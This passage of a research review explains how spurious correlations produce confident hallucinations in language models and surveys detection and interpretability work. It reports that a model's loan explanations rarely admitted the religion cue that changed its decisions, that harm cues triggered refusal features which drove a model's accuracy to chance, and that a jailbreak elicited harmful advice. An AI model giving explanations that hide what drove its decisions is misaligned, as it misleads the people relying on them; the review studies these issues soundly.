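each with probability at least 1 − δ. Here δ can be any number between 0 and 1, and U = C/(δnᵅ) for positive constants C and α, so U shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Any fixed threshold below 0.98 will eventually let through the answers about new points in the correlated region, including the 1% that are wrong. In the noisy region the detector works, because the learner's confidence about new points is close to 0.

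Wang and colleagues also examine two other kinds of learner. If a penalty keeps the predictions smooth, the learner ignores individual coin flips, and the detector wrongly flags training examples in the noisy region. If each training example influences only its immediate surroundings, the learner can memorise all the examples and have no confidence anywhere else. This makes detection easy, but the learner has learned nothing it can apply to new cases.

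The theorem leaves open a narrow possibility of using confidence to distinguish training examples from new points. A learner that fits the training labels exactly has a confidence of 1 on the training examples and about 0.98 on new points in the correlated region, so a threshold of 0.99 could in principle separate them. But that threshold would also reject every correct prediction about a new point, so the learner could no longer use what it had learned from the correlation.

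Kernel regression is also very different from a chatbot. The mathematics carries over to neural networks in the limit of extremely wide layers, but language models learn to predict words, not to fit labels of +1 and −1. Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network on a problem of this kind, and the detector's AUROC fell as the correlated region grew. The theorem shows how generalisation can produce misplaced confidence, but not how often this happens in a commercial model.

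### The test on GPT-5 and other existing models

To study models trained by others, Wang and colleagues needed a substitute for ρ. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and took each model's most common answer over ten attempts. They then measured how strongly the names and terms in the question were linked to those in the answer across Wikipedia:

J = (articles that mention both) / (articles that mention at least one).

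When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. For "computer scientist", J was 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. The model apparently gave an answer that suited computer scientists in general.

Wang and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by J. They accessed GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 through programming interfaces and examined only the models' ratings of their own confidence and the agreement among repeated answers, both of which increased with J. For two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, they also tested the detectors from the earlier experiments. Detection steadily worsened as J rose, and in the highest group most methods were barely better than guessing.

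The results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 are weaker evidence than those for the two smaller models, because higher confidence is appropriate if the answers are also right more often. Ni and colleagues found that right answers appear with the subject of the question much more often than wrong ones do. The AUROC results don't have this problem, because they compare right and wrong answers directly. But the questions in the five groups may differ in other ways that affect detection. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction* argues that published detector scores partly reflect clues in the questions themselves, and these clues may be less useful in some groups than in others.

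Co-occurrence is a rough measure of spurious correlation, because a high co-occurrence score (J) may reflect a real and relevant connection, or the fame of the people and places involved. To account for fame, Ni and colleagues measured the link between co-occurrence and confidence while holding the fame of the question's subject and of the answer constant. They measured fame by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover each.

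Among wrong answers, the resulting correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 for film directors and from 0.14 to 0.66 for performers of songs, so fame can't explain the whole effect. But the link practically disappeared for the birthplaces of basketball players, the task most like the surname experiment, where the correlations were between −0.10 and 0.04.

One reason is that the players rarely appeared in the same articles as the cities. The median for ChatGPT's wrong answers was one article. Counting articles that mention both a player and a city would also miss a correlation between a type of surname and a country. A model could guess "Moscow" from a Russian surname even if no article mentioned that player and Moscow together. Similarly, in the Adve example, the strong link was with her profession, and J for her own name was tiny with either answer (0.0006 and 0.0002).

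Ni and colleagues also improved detection by adding co-occurrence to the model's confidence, which raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. This helps because wrong answers usually have weaker links to the subject than right ones. But an error like "Tokyo" for Yutaka Abe's place of death has a stronger link than the correct answer, so adding co-occurrence could make the detector more likely to accept it.

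### When the wrong answer is simply famous

A model can also favor an answer because it is well known, whether or not it is strongly connected to the subject. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views.

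Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was, while accuracy fell from 45% for low-popularity choices to 3% for high-popularity ones. Much of the fall in accuracy comes from the design of the test, because most of the correct answers were obscure and several versions deliberately added famous wrong options. The absence of a matching fall in confidence is more informative.

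Famous wrong options didn't always lead to more errors. Llama 3 8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options and 45.5% with the most popular ones. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a very famous name may be easier to rule out if it doesn't fit the question. Two more capable models did worse with the popular options: Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. The researchers recorded only the choices of these two commercial models, so the results don't show how confident the models were in their errors.

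### Errors that persist when the question is repeated

Newer models have replaced the four that Wang and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, and a stronger model might make fewer such errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, examined how errors change with model size. They looked for questions where a model's main answer was wrong and 15 further attempts all gave an answer with the same meaning.

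On a set of science questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between attempts. Errors that the models repeated on every attempt stayed about as common or became slightly more common. If this trend continues, repeated questioning will fail to reveal a growing share of errors.

Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones. Much of this difference follows from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors, since a method that measures disagreement can't find any when all 16 answers agree. Other detectors, which don't rely on disagreement, also did worse on the repeated errors. For the probability of the answer, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.86 on the errors that varied and 0.46 to 0.63 on the repeated ones. When the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability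 of "True" as its confidence, the ranges were 0.67 to 0.85 and 0.53 to 0.75.

Tan and colleagues didn't determine what caused the repeated errors, and a spurious correlation is only one possibility. *HACK* (2025) describes highly certain errors that occur even when other checks show that the model has the right answer. Cheang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about correlations. They found that standard detection methods are ineffective for false answers driven by an association with the subject.

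Models express doubt about some of their persistent errors only when instructed to. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with up to 30 rewordings of each question and with different instructions and sampling settings. At first, 36% of the wrong answers came from questions that the model never got right and never expressed doubt about. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced that share to 4%. A single expression of doubt, under any condition, was enough to take a question out of this group.

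The remaining errors were harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of them, compared with 34% of the larger set of errors made before the new instruction, though results varied widely between detectors. The detectors gave their highest suspicion scores to answers in which the model had already expressed doubt. A test that counts those answers as hallucinations can therefore overstate how well a detector finds confident errors.

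The 4% is not an estimate of how many errors come from correlations. If a model said that Obama was born in Chicago under one wording of a question and Honolulu under another, Kim and colleagues would put that error in a different group, even if the answer "Chicago" came from a learned association.

Comparing models can also reveal errors that one model repeats. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions for which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Comparing their answers would therefore expose many of these errors, though it would not show which model was wrong. The method is less promising when a correlation is common in ordinary text. Kandpal and colleagues found that similar patterns of co-occurrence appear in different training collections, so two models may have learned the same misleading association and agree on the wrong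 answer.

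## What a model's internal activity shows about an error

A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, and some of them may carry information that the probability of an answer, a single number, lacks. For example, GPT-J probably associated Yutaka Abe with both Kyoto and Tokyo, and a probe might detect a conflict like that in the hidden state. But no hidden state can reveal the birthplace of someone who appears nowhere in the training text.

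### Evidence for a signal of truth

The best-known evidence comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), which reports on probes trained at different layers and positions of Mistral-7B-Instruct and other models. The probes detected errors best at the words that carry the answer, such as "Columbia" when a model writes that the capital of South Carolina is Columbia, a centre of government and education. They worked best in the middle to later layers, and the pattern was much the same for nearly all the models and datasets.

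A strong signal also appeared at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The researchers suggest that it encodes the model's general ability to answer the question correctly. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes detection before an answer from detection after the model has processed the answer. A signal that precedes the answer is useful as an early warning, but it may reflect only how familiar the subject is.

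Later studies examined long answers instead of short ones. In a long answer, a model may invent a court case or a citation in the middle of accurate text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores each word part separately. On long answers from its two main models, linear probes had an AUROC above 0.85, and probes combined with LoRA, a small set of trainable additions to the model, exceeded 0.89. Entropy scored 0.74 on one model and 0.71 on the other. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine entities, the best probes caught about two-thirds of the invented ones, and entropy caught about 30%.

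Entropy did much better on short trivia questions, scoring 0.94 and 0.84, but the LoRA probes still beat it with more than 0.96. The LoRA probes also worked on three other models after training on only 2,000 annotated samples from each. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.9 for linear probes on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model with web search labeled the training examples, so the probes learned from checks against outside sources.

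These results leave little doubt that hidden states contain something that goes with being wrong. They don't establish what it is.

### What a probe responds to

In Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, the researchers asked where a probe's verdict comes from, using 12 models and four sets of questions. They began by measuring how much the attention paid to a question's key words affects the verdict. For an attention weight A, they calculated

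saliency = | A × ∂L/∂A |,

where L is the probe's penalty for a wrong verdict. The scores formed two clusters, one near zero and the other much higher.

They then blocked all attention to the key words of the question. Some verdicts flipped, and Luo and colleagues call these question-anchored. The rest stayed the same, and they call these answer-anchored. Because the flip defines the two groups, it can't also prove that they differ, so the researchers ran other tests. When they deleted the question and gave the model only its own answer, the probe's output changed substantially in the question-anchored cases and hardly at all in the others. Blocking attention to random words of the question made little difference.

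When a verdict is answer-anchored, the probe must be responding to something in the answer itself, perhaps traces of a guess, and not to whether the answer fits the question. Answer-anchored verdicts more often involved obscure subjects, and the model got fewer of those cases right. Question-anchored verdicts were more common for well-known subjects.

In another test, Luo and colleagues took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question. Suppose "South Carolina" becomes "Denmark" while the answer remains "Columbia". Question-anchored verdicts flipped more often than answer-anchored ones, so the probe responds to some relation between question and answer. That relation could be truth or association, because the swap makes the answer wrong and also pairs Columbia with a place it has no strong link to.

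To distinguish truth from association, one could keep the state and replace "capital" with "largest city". South Carolina's largest city is Charleston, so "Columbia" would be false but still strongly associated with the state. Luo and colleagues change only the subject in their main comparison.

### False answers that resemble recall

Cheang and colleagues tested this harder kind of error. They turned facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Each was missing the name of the person's father, mother or spouse, or the person's date of birth. None was missing a birthplace, so their example about Obama and Chicago is only an illustration. Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of the sentences correctly, and Mistral-7B 3,354.

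For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's name and compared the model's predictions before and after. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, P and Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q).

If there are only two possible answers, the divergence is 0.01 when blocking changes their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.37 when it changes them to 0.1 and 0.9. Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. They classified wrong answers above it as associated hallucinations and those below it as unassociated. By this standard, 16% of Llama's errors (1,406 of 8,787) and 14% of Mistral's were associated.

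They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 of each for testing. These are the average AUROC values over five random splits of the data:

| What the detector uses | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
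| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A detector with its threshold set at 0.5 caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. Asking the model the same question five times and measuring how often its answers agreed did no better on associated errors, with an AUROC of about 0.62.

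Training the models to refuse gave a similar result. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it hadn't learned to tell associated errors from correct answers. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that led to such errors.

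Associated errors also made up a larger share of the errors about well-known people. They accounted for 1% of Llama's errors about the least popular subjects and 29% of its errors about the most popular. Most errors were therefore of the kind that probes can detect, even for the most popular subjects.

### How much the labels build in

Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors because they depended on the subject at least as much as an average correct answer did. It is therefore unsurprising that attention to the subject fails to separate these errors from correct answers. The threshold is also rather arbitrary, because if correct answers' dependence on the subject were spread evenly around its average, about half of those answers would fall on the "unassociated" side.

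The researchers acknowledge the problem and offer other checks. They corrupted the hidden states at the subject's name and at the last position. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but had less effect on unassociated errors. This evidence is only partly independent of the labels, because information about the subject has to travel through attention to reach the end of the sentence.

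The strength of the subject's hidden states is better evidence, because measuring it doesn't involve blocking anything. Cheang and colleagues measured strength by the norm, the square root of the sum of a hidden state's squared values. The norm for associated errors was close to the norm for correct answers in every layer, while the norm for unassociated errors was about 5% lower in Llama's middle layers. Hidden states at the last position also formed clusters. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means complete separation, the separation from correct answers was 0.40 for Llama's unassociated errors and 0.00 for its associated errors.

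The evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that hidden states mainly reflect recall and not truth. The best probe reached 0.69 on Llama's associated errors (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the hidden states contained some information about which answers were wrong. That probe used the final layer, at the position from which the model produces its answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* found better results in earlier layers and at the words of the answer, so a probe placed there might do somewhat better. The paper's conclusion also rests on only four kinds of fact about people and two fairly small models without chat training.

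The high scores in other probe studies are compatible with these findings. If 16% of errors are associated, with an AUROC of 0.69, and the other 84% have an AUROC of 0.93, the overall figure is 0.89. Invented court cases and citations may include an even smaller share of associated errors, though the studies of invented entities didn't separate the two kinds. The calculation assumes a separate probe for each kind of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on both kinds together, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

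### Testing a single answer with activation patching

A probe's score provides little evidence of how the model arrived at a particular answer, but activation patching provides more. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a hidden state, and inserts it at the corresponding place while the model processes a different prompt. If the answer changes, the saved state carried information that affected the answer.

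A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" and the same sentence about Angela Merkel with "Hamburg". A researcher could replace the hidden state for Obama's name with the one for Merkel's, one layer at a time. If replacing it in an early layer changes the answer to "Hamburg" but replacing it in a late layer doesn't, the model must have moved the information about the person to other positions between those layers.

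Patching tests causation by changing the model's calculation and measuring the effect, whereas a probe may pick up something that the model never uses. But each patching test needs a new run, and a prompt of ten word parts in a model with 32 layers has 320 places to try. Attribution patching, a faster approximation, estimates the effects from gradients. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that these methods can find the parts of a network that matter without showing what those parts do.

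### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* introduced a method to fill that gap. A language model's individual units, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things, so a diagram of neurons is hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using a different set of units called features. The training penalises inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once. On the order of a hundred features are active at each position, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the idea of a capital city.

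An attribution graph is a diagram of the features behind one output. For a feature s that feeds into a feature t, the strength of the connection is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight between them on this prompt. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming connections. With invented numbers, if a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.2, it contributes 0.6.

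Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the least influential ones, which typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. It also contained what the researchers call "shortcut" reasoning, which skipped Texas. Both led to the right answer, so no one could have told from the answer alone that there were two.

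The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the Texas features in Claude itself and activating features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the step through Texas affected its original answer.

### A signal that the subject is familiar

The same study found a possible reason why a model answers some questions it should decline. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it had no definitive record of him. The graph showed a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in conversations with a user. Features for unfamiliar names made this group more active.

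When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features linked to Jordan activated other features that represent a known entity or a known answer, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly. Suppressing these features enough made the model decline to answer.

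This error has two causes. The model's familiarity with Karpathy's name helped suppress its refusal to answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute its choice of paper to his reputation in deep learning, the paper's field. A correlation between a person and a field may therefore produce a false answer only because another signal has let the model answer.

Cheang and colleagues found the most associated errors about well-known subjects. A familiarity signal that suppresses refusal would make a chatbot more likely to give users such errors. Such a signal can't explain their finding, because the models they studied hadn't been trained to refuse questions.

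The account is incomplete even for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked were much stronger than the features' normal activity. An informal experiment on Google's Gemma 2 2B, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, found that, in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and that manipulating the familiarity features still affected this false answer. Familiarity with a subject therefore doesn't depend on having the right fact about it.

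An internal signal that a question is unanswerable doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse to answer. An informal study of Llama 3.1 8B, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, found a clear internal representation of whether a question has an answer, but this was separate from the model's tendency to decline.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The figure is their own rough estimate, and the prompts weren't a random sample of the questions people ask. They also say that even in the successful cases, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

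One reason is that the substitute network is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on a small research model, leaving out prompts that the model got wrong or completed with more than 80% confidence, which made the test fairly demanding. The best version predicted the same next word as the model in 50% of cases. For an individual graph, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these terms. A matching output also doesn't prove that the two networks computed it in the same way.

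The graphs also don't explain the pattern of attention, and this gap matters more for learned correlations. In the standard account of factual recall, attention selects one attribute from the many that a model associates with a subject. The graphs can show that information about Chicago moved from Obama's name to the end of the sentence, but not why attention selected Chicago instead of Honolulu.

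The features are also less clear-cut than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. When they studied addition, where they could check every case exactly, they found that they had mislabelled many features by relying on example texts. An interpretation such as "known entity" is much harder to check than one about digits.

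### Newer tools and what their makers expect of them

Much of the work since 2025 has tried to remove the manual labour. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is an open library for building and testing such graphs, which its developers tried on models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) fully automated the description of a graph. Their software groups features by what activates them and what they affect, and a language model writes and scores an explanation for each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found groups of features responsible for harmful advice after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

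In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) took the simpler approach of giving the feature descriptions directly to a language model. On 100 two-step questions about capitals, the model found a group of features for the intermediate step in 97. This is much better than "about a quarter", but the task was easier because the researchers knew which step to look for. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of completed Wikipedia passages and had a language model pick out the interesting ones for people to review.

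*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses graphs for detection instead. It takes graphs from a small Gemma model, labels them by whether the code the model wrote was correct, and trains a classifier to predict correctness from the graphs. The classifier has the same potential weakness as a probe, since it can use anything that separates its training examples. The project skips prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the graphs manageable.

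Other tools are meant to show the intermediate steps more quickly. The Jacobian lens translates a hidden state into the concepts it represents by estimating how changes in that state would affect later calculations. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Such a tool might show that "Texas" was present without mapping all the connections around it.

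The teams that build these tools have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components, but now concentrates on monitoring and finding the causes of particular incidents. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written explanations less useful as evidence.

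Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes that full explanations are so distant. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that neurons are hopelessly mixed, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, researchers could study the original network and avoid the errors that a substitute introduces. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and researchers who understood most neurons individually would still have to work out how they combined to produce a given answer.

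### Which causes the tools can tell apart

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can often distinguish errors that depend on the subject from errors that don't. They can do this for individual answers by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name, although they have to choose where to draw the line between the two kinds of error. In some cases, they can also show that a model answered because the name was familiar.

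A model's internal activity can sometimes show that a wrong answer has nothing to do with missing knowledge or a misleading association. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. Features that detect harm interacted with features linked to refusal, and this stopped the model's attention from focusing on the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. Judged by the model's answers alone, these errors would have looked like missing knowledge, though the results are preliminary.

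A graph might show where a model's reasoning went wrong on a question with several steps. When GPT-4 named Elon Musk instead of Jeff Bezos partway through a chain of clues, researchers could see the mistake in its written reasoning. If a model makes the same mistake without writing it down, a group of features for Musk could show it. The high success rate on questions about capitals is encouraging, though those questions are much simpler.

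A shortcut is harder to distinguish from a falsehood that the model has learned as a fact. A model might give Chicago as Obama's birthplace because the two names often appear together in its training data, or because the data often repeats that false statement. In both cases, there would be a path from "Obama" to "Chicago". A researcher could test the role of the word "born" by replacing its hidden state with one from a sentence about where Obama taught law. If "Chicago" loses most of its probability, the answer depended on the relation in the question, which points to a learned falsehood. If the probability barely changes, the result is ambiguous, because Chicago is the right answer to the new question. A better test would use a relation for which Chicago is wrong, such as where he went to secondary school. If the model still outputs "Chicago", its answer probably depends mostly on the name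 rather than the relation.

None of these tests can show whether an answer is true. If a model answers "Chicago" both when asked where Obama taught law and when asked where he was born, the graphs for the two answers could contain the same features, with the same strong connection between those features. Researchers still have to look outside the model to find out which answer is right.

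## Finding a correlation that nobody has suspected

If researchers suspect that Obama's name leads a model to "Chicago", they can change the question and see whether the answer changes. Pfungst solved the case of Clever Hans in much the same way, once he suspected that the horse was responding to the questioner. But a language model has learned a vast number of associations, and nobody can list in advance the ones that will lead it to wrong answers.

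### Why a named shortcut is easier to test

A tester can check a suspected shortcut by comparing the model's answers with and without the cue. If nobody suspects the shortcut, the tester first has to choose which cues to compare, and there may be many. A biography with 30 details has 30 candidates if the shortcut uses a single detail, 435 if it uses two together and 4,060 if it uses three.

Testing more cues also produces more false alarms. If a tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each cue and tests 1,000 cues that have no effect, about 50 will appear to have one. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk by the number of cues, leaving 0.005% for each. A test this strict can easily miss a weak shortcut unless the tester has a very large number of examples.

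An ordinary test score doesn't reveal an unsuspected correlation, just as it couldn't expose the network that told stars from moons by their location. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of programs that detect fake news and sarcasm, recommends testing on at least one other collection of examples and checking how much of the accuracy depends on the length of the texts. The other collection can expose a shortcut that nobody has suspected, unless the shortcut works there too.

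### Scoring groups separately

Once a tester suspects a correlation, the simplest test is to divide the questions into those that fit it and those that don't. Suppose the tester asks a model for the birthplaces of 1,000 people. For 950 of them, the surname suggests the right place, and the model gets 98% right, or 931. For the other 50, the surname suggests the wrong place, and the model gets 40% right, or 20. The overall score is 95.1%, which almost completely hides the failure on those 50 people. If a new version doubled its score on them, the overall score would rise by only two percentage points.

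For this reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the lowest score of any group, which here is 40%. They can calculate it only if they know which cue to group by. A low score also doesn't prove that the surname caused the errors, because the 50 people might be more obscure than the rest.

### Changing one cue and keeping the rest fixed

A counterfactual test deals with that objection. The tester writes two versions of each question that differ only in the suspected cue, gives both to the model, and counts how often the answer changes in each direction.

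Factual questions are hard to test this way because replacing a real person's name usually changes the right answer. Decisions about people are easier to test. For example, a bank can check whether a model's loan decisions depend on an applicant's religion by changing the religion and keeping the finances the same.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran such tests on seven models that had to decide on job interviews, loans and university admissions. Only the pairs in which the decision changed are evidence of an effect. If b is the number of applicants whom the model accepts only with the cue, and c the number whom it accepts only without it, the usual statistic (McNemar's) is

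(b − c)² / (b + c).

Suppose adding a cue to 1,000 applications turns 60 rejections into acceptances and 20 acceptances into rejections. The cue raises the acceptance rate by 4 percentage points, and McNemar's statistic is 40²/80 = 20. If the cue had no effect, a value at least that high would occur less than once in 100,000 tests.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they belonged to a minority religion. For one pair of applications with identical finances, its explanations described the debt as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Its explanations gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed, so someone reading them would rarely have learned that religion affected the decision.

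### Software that proposes its own suspects

Arcuschin and colleagues used software to choose the cues. For each task, it picked 30 varied applications and prompted a language model to list details that might affect a decision. The software then generated the paired versions, and another model rejected 42% of the candidate cues because their versions also differed in other ways. The software reported a cue if its effect was significant after a Bonferroni correction and the tested model rarely gave it as a reason.

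It found biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as gender and race bias, and others they hadn't covered. QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for any language. Two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. These effects were about 3 to 4 percentage points.

To see how much the software missed, the researchers gave a model secret biases through its instructions. The software found 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because it mistook ordinary financial reasoning for an open mention of the bias.

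The more serious limit is that the software can only test cues that the language model proposes. The model proposed Spanish ability and formal writing, which a thoughtful person might also have suspected. It is much less likely to propose a correlation that arises from some oddity of the training data and makes no sense to a reader.

Two other methods look for suspected correlations in a model's behavior. *BiasScope* (2026) studies models that judge other models' answers. It applies known biases to the answers, uses a second model to look for new biases in the results, and keeps those that have an effect on separate test data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) studies reward models, which score answers during post-training. It used 50 pairs of scored answers to identify six suspected biases, including preferences for redundant detail, polished language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Extra training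 based on these suspected biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias, which is some evidence that the biases were real.

### Working back from wrong answers

Another approach is to start with errors and look for the cue behind each one. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* for models that answer questions about images. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o got wrong. They then used GPT-4o to identify 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

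The researchers then tested the explanations. For example, a model might classify a sunny scene as rainy because someone in it is holding an umbrella. To test this, they generated ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without one. They kept a correlation only if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in at least one of three models, which left 124.

None of the 15 models tested did better than random guessing on the 124 original questions. Guessing would score 40.7%, and the best model scored 35.0%. GPT-4o scored 17.3%, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected the questions from its errors. The generated images with the misleading cue are a fairer test. The best model got 50.5% of those right, and every model scored at least 33 percentage points lower on them than on ordinary questions.

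The 124 cases are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but correlations could cause more than that. A case was counted only if GPT-4o proposed a correlation as the explanation and a person found it convincing, so the count leaves out any cue too strange for either to notice.

*Seeing What's Not There* (2025) describes SpurLens, which uses GPT-4 and object-detection software to identify misleading visual cues without human help. Removing a cue made models worse at recognising objects that were present. When the object was absent, cues associated with it made models more than ten times as likely to report it. The same association can therefore help with one image and cause a hallucination in another. Similarly, associating Obama with Chicago can help a model answer one question about him but not another.

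Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tried to remove the problem. They trained a small Qwen model on generated images for some of the correlations and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the others rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so it had learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore. But its overall performance fell by about 14%, and the researchers suggest that part of models' normal accuracy depends on such shortcuts.

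### Testing for consistency

A tester who doesn't suspect a particular correlation can also ask several closely related questions and see whether the model gets all of them right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents such a test. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

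The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the five models' average fell to 85.8%. Lack of ability can't explain the drop, because the same models succeeded on every group when they needed only one success in several tries.

Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time, so inconsistency can come from random slips as well as from shortcuts. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong.

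The choice of variants matters too. If a model always answers "Chicago" when asked where Obama was born, rewording the question won't reveal the error. A question about his secondary school might expose the association, but a tester would have to think to ask it.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Stronger models have since replaced the ones Yang and colleagues tested, but images remain a weak point.

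### Explanations for models with planted shortcuts

Software that explains a model's decisions might spare a tester from having to guess which cues the model uses. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on image classifiers in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. They asked whether an explanation would alert her to the problem.

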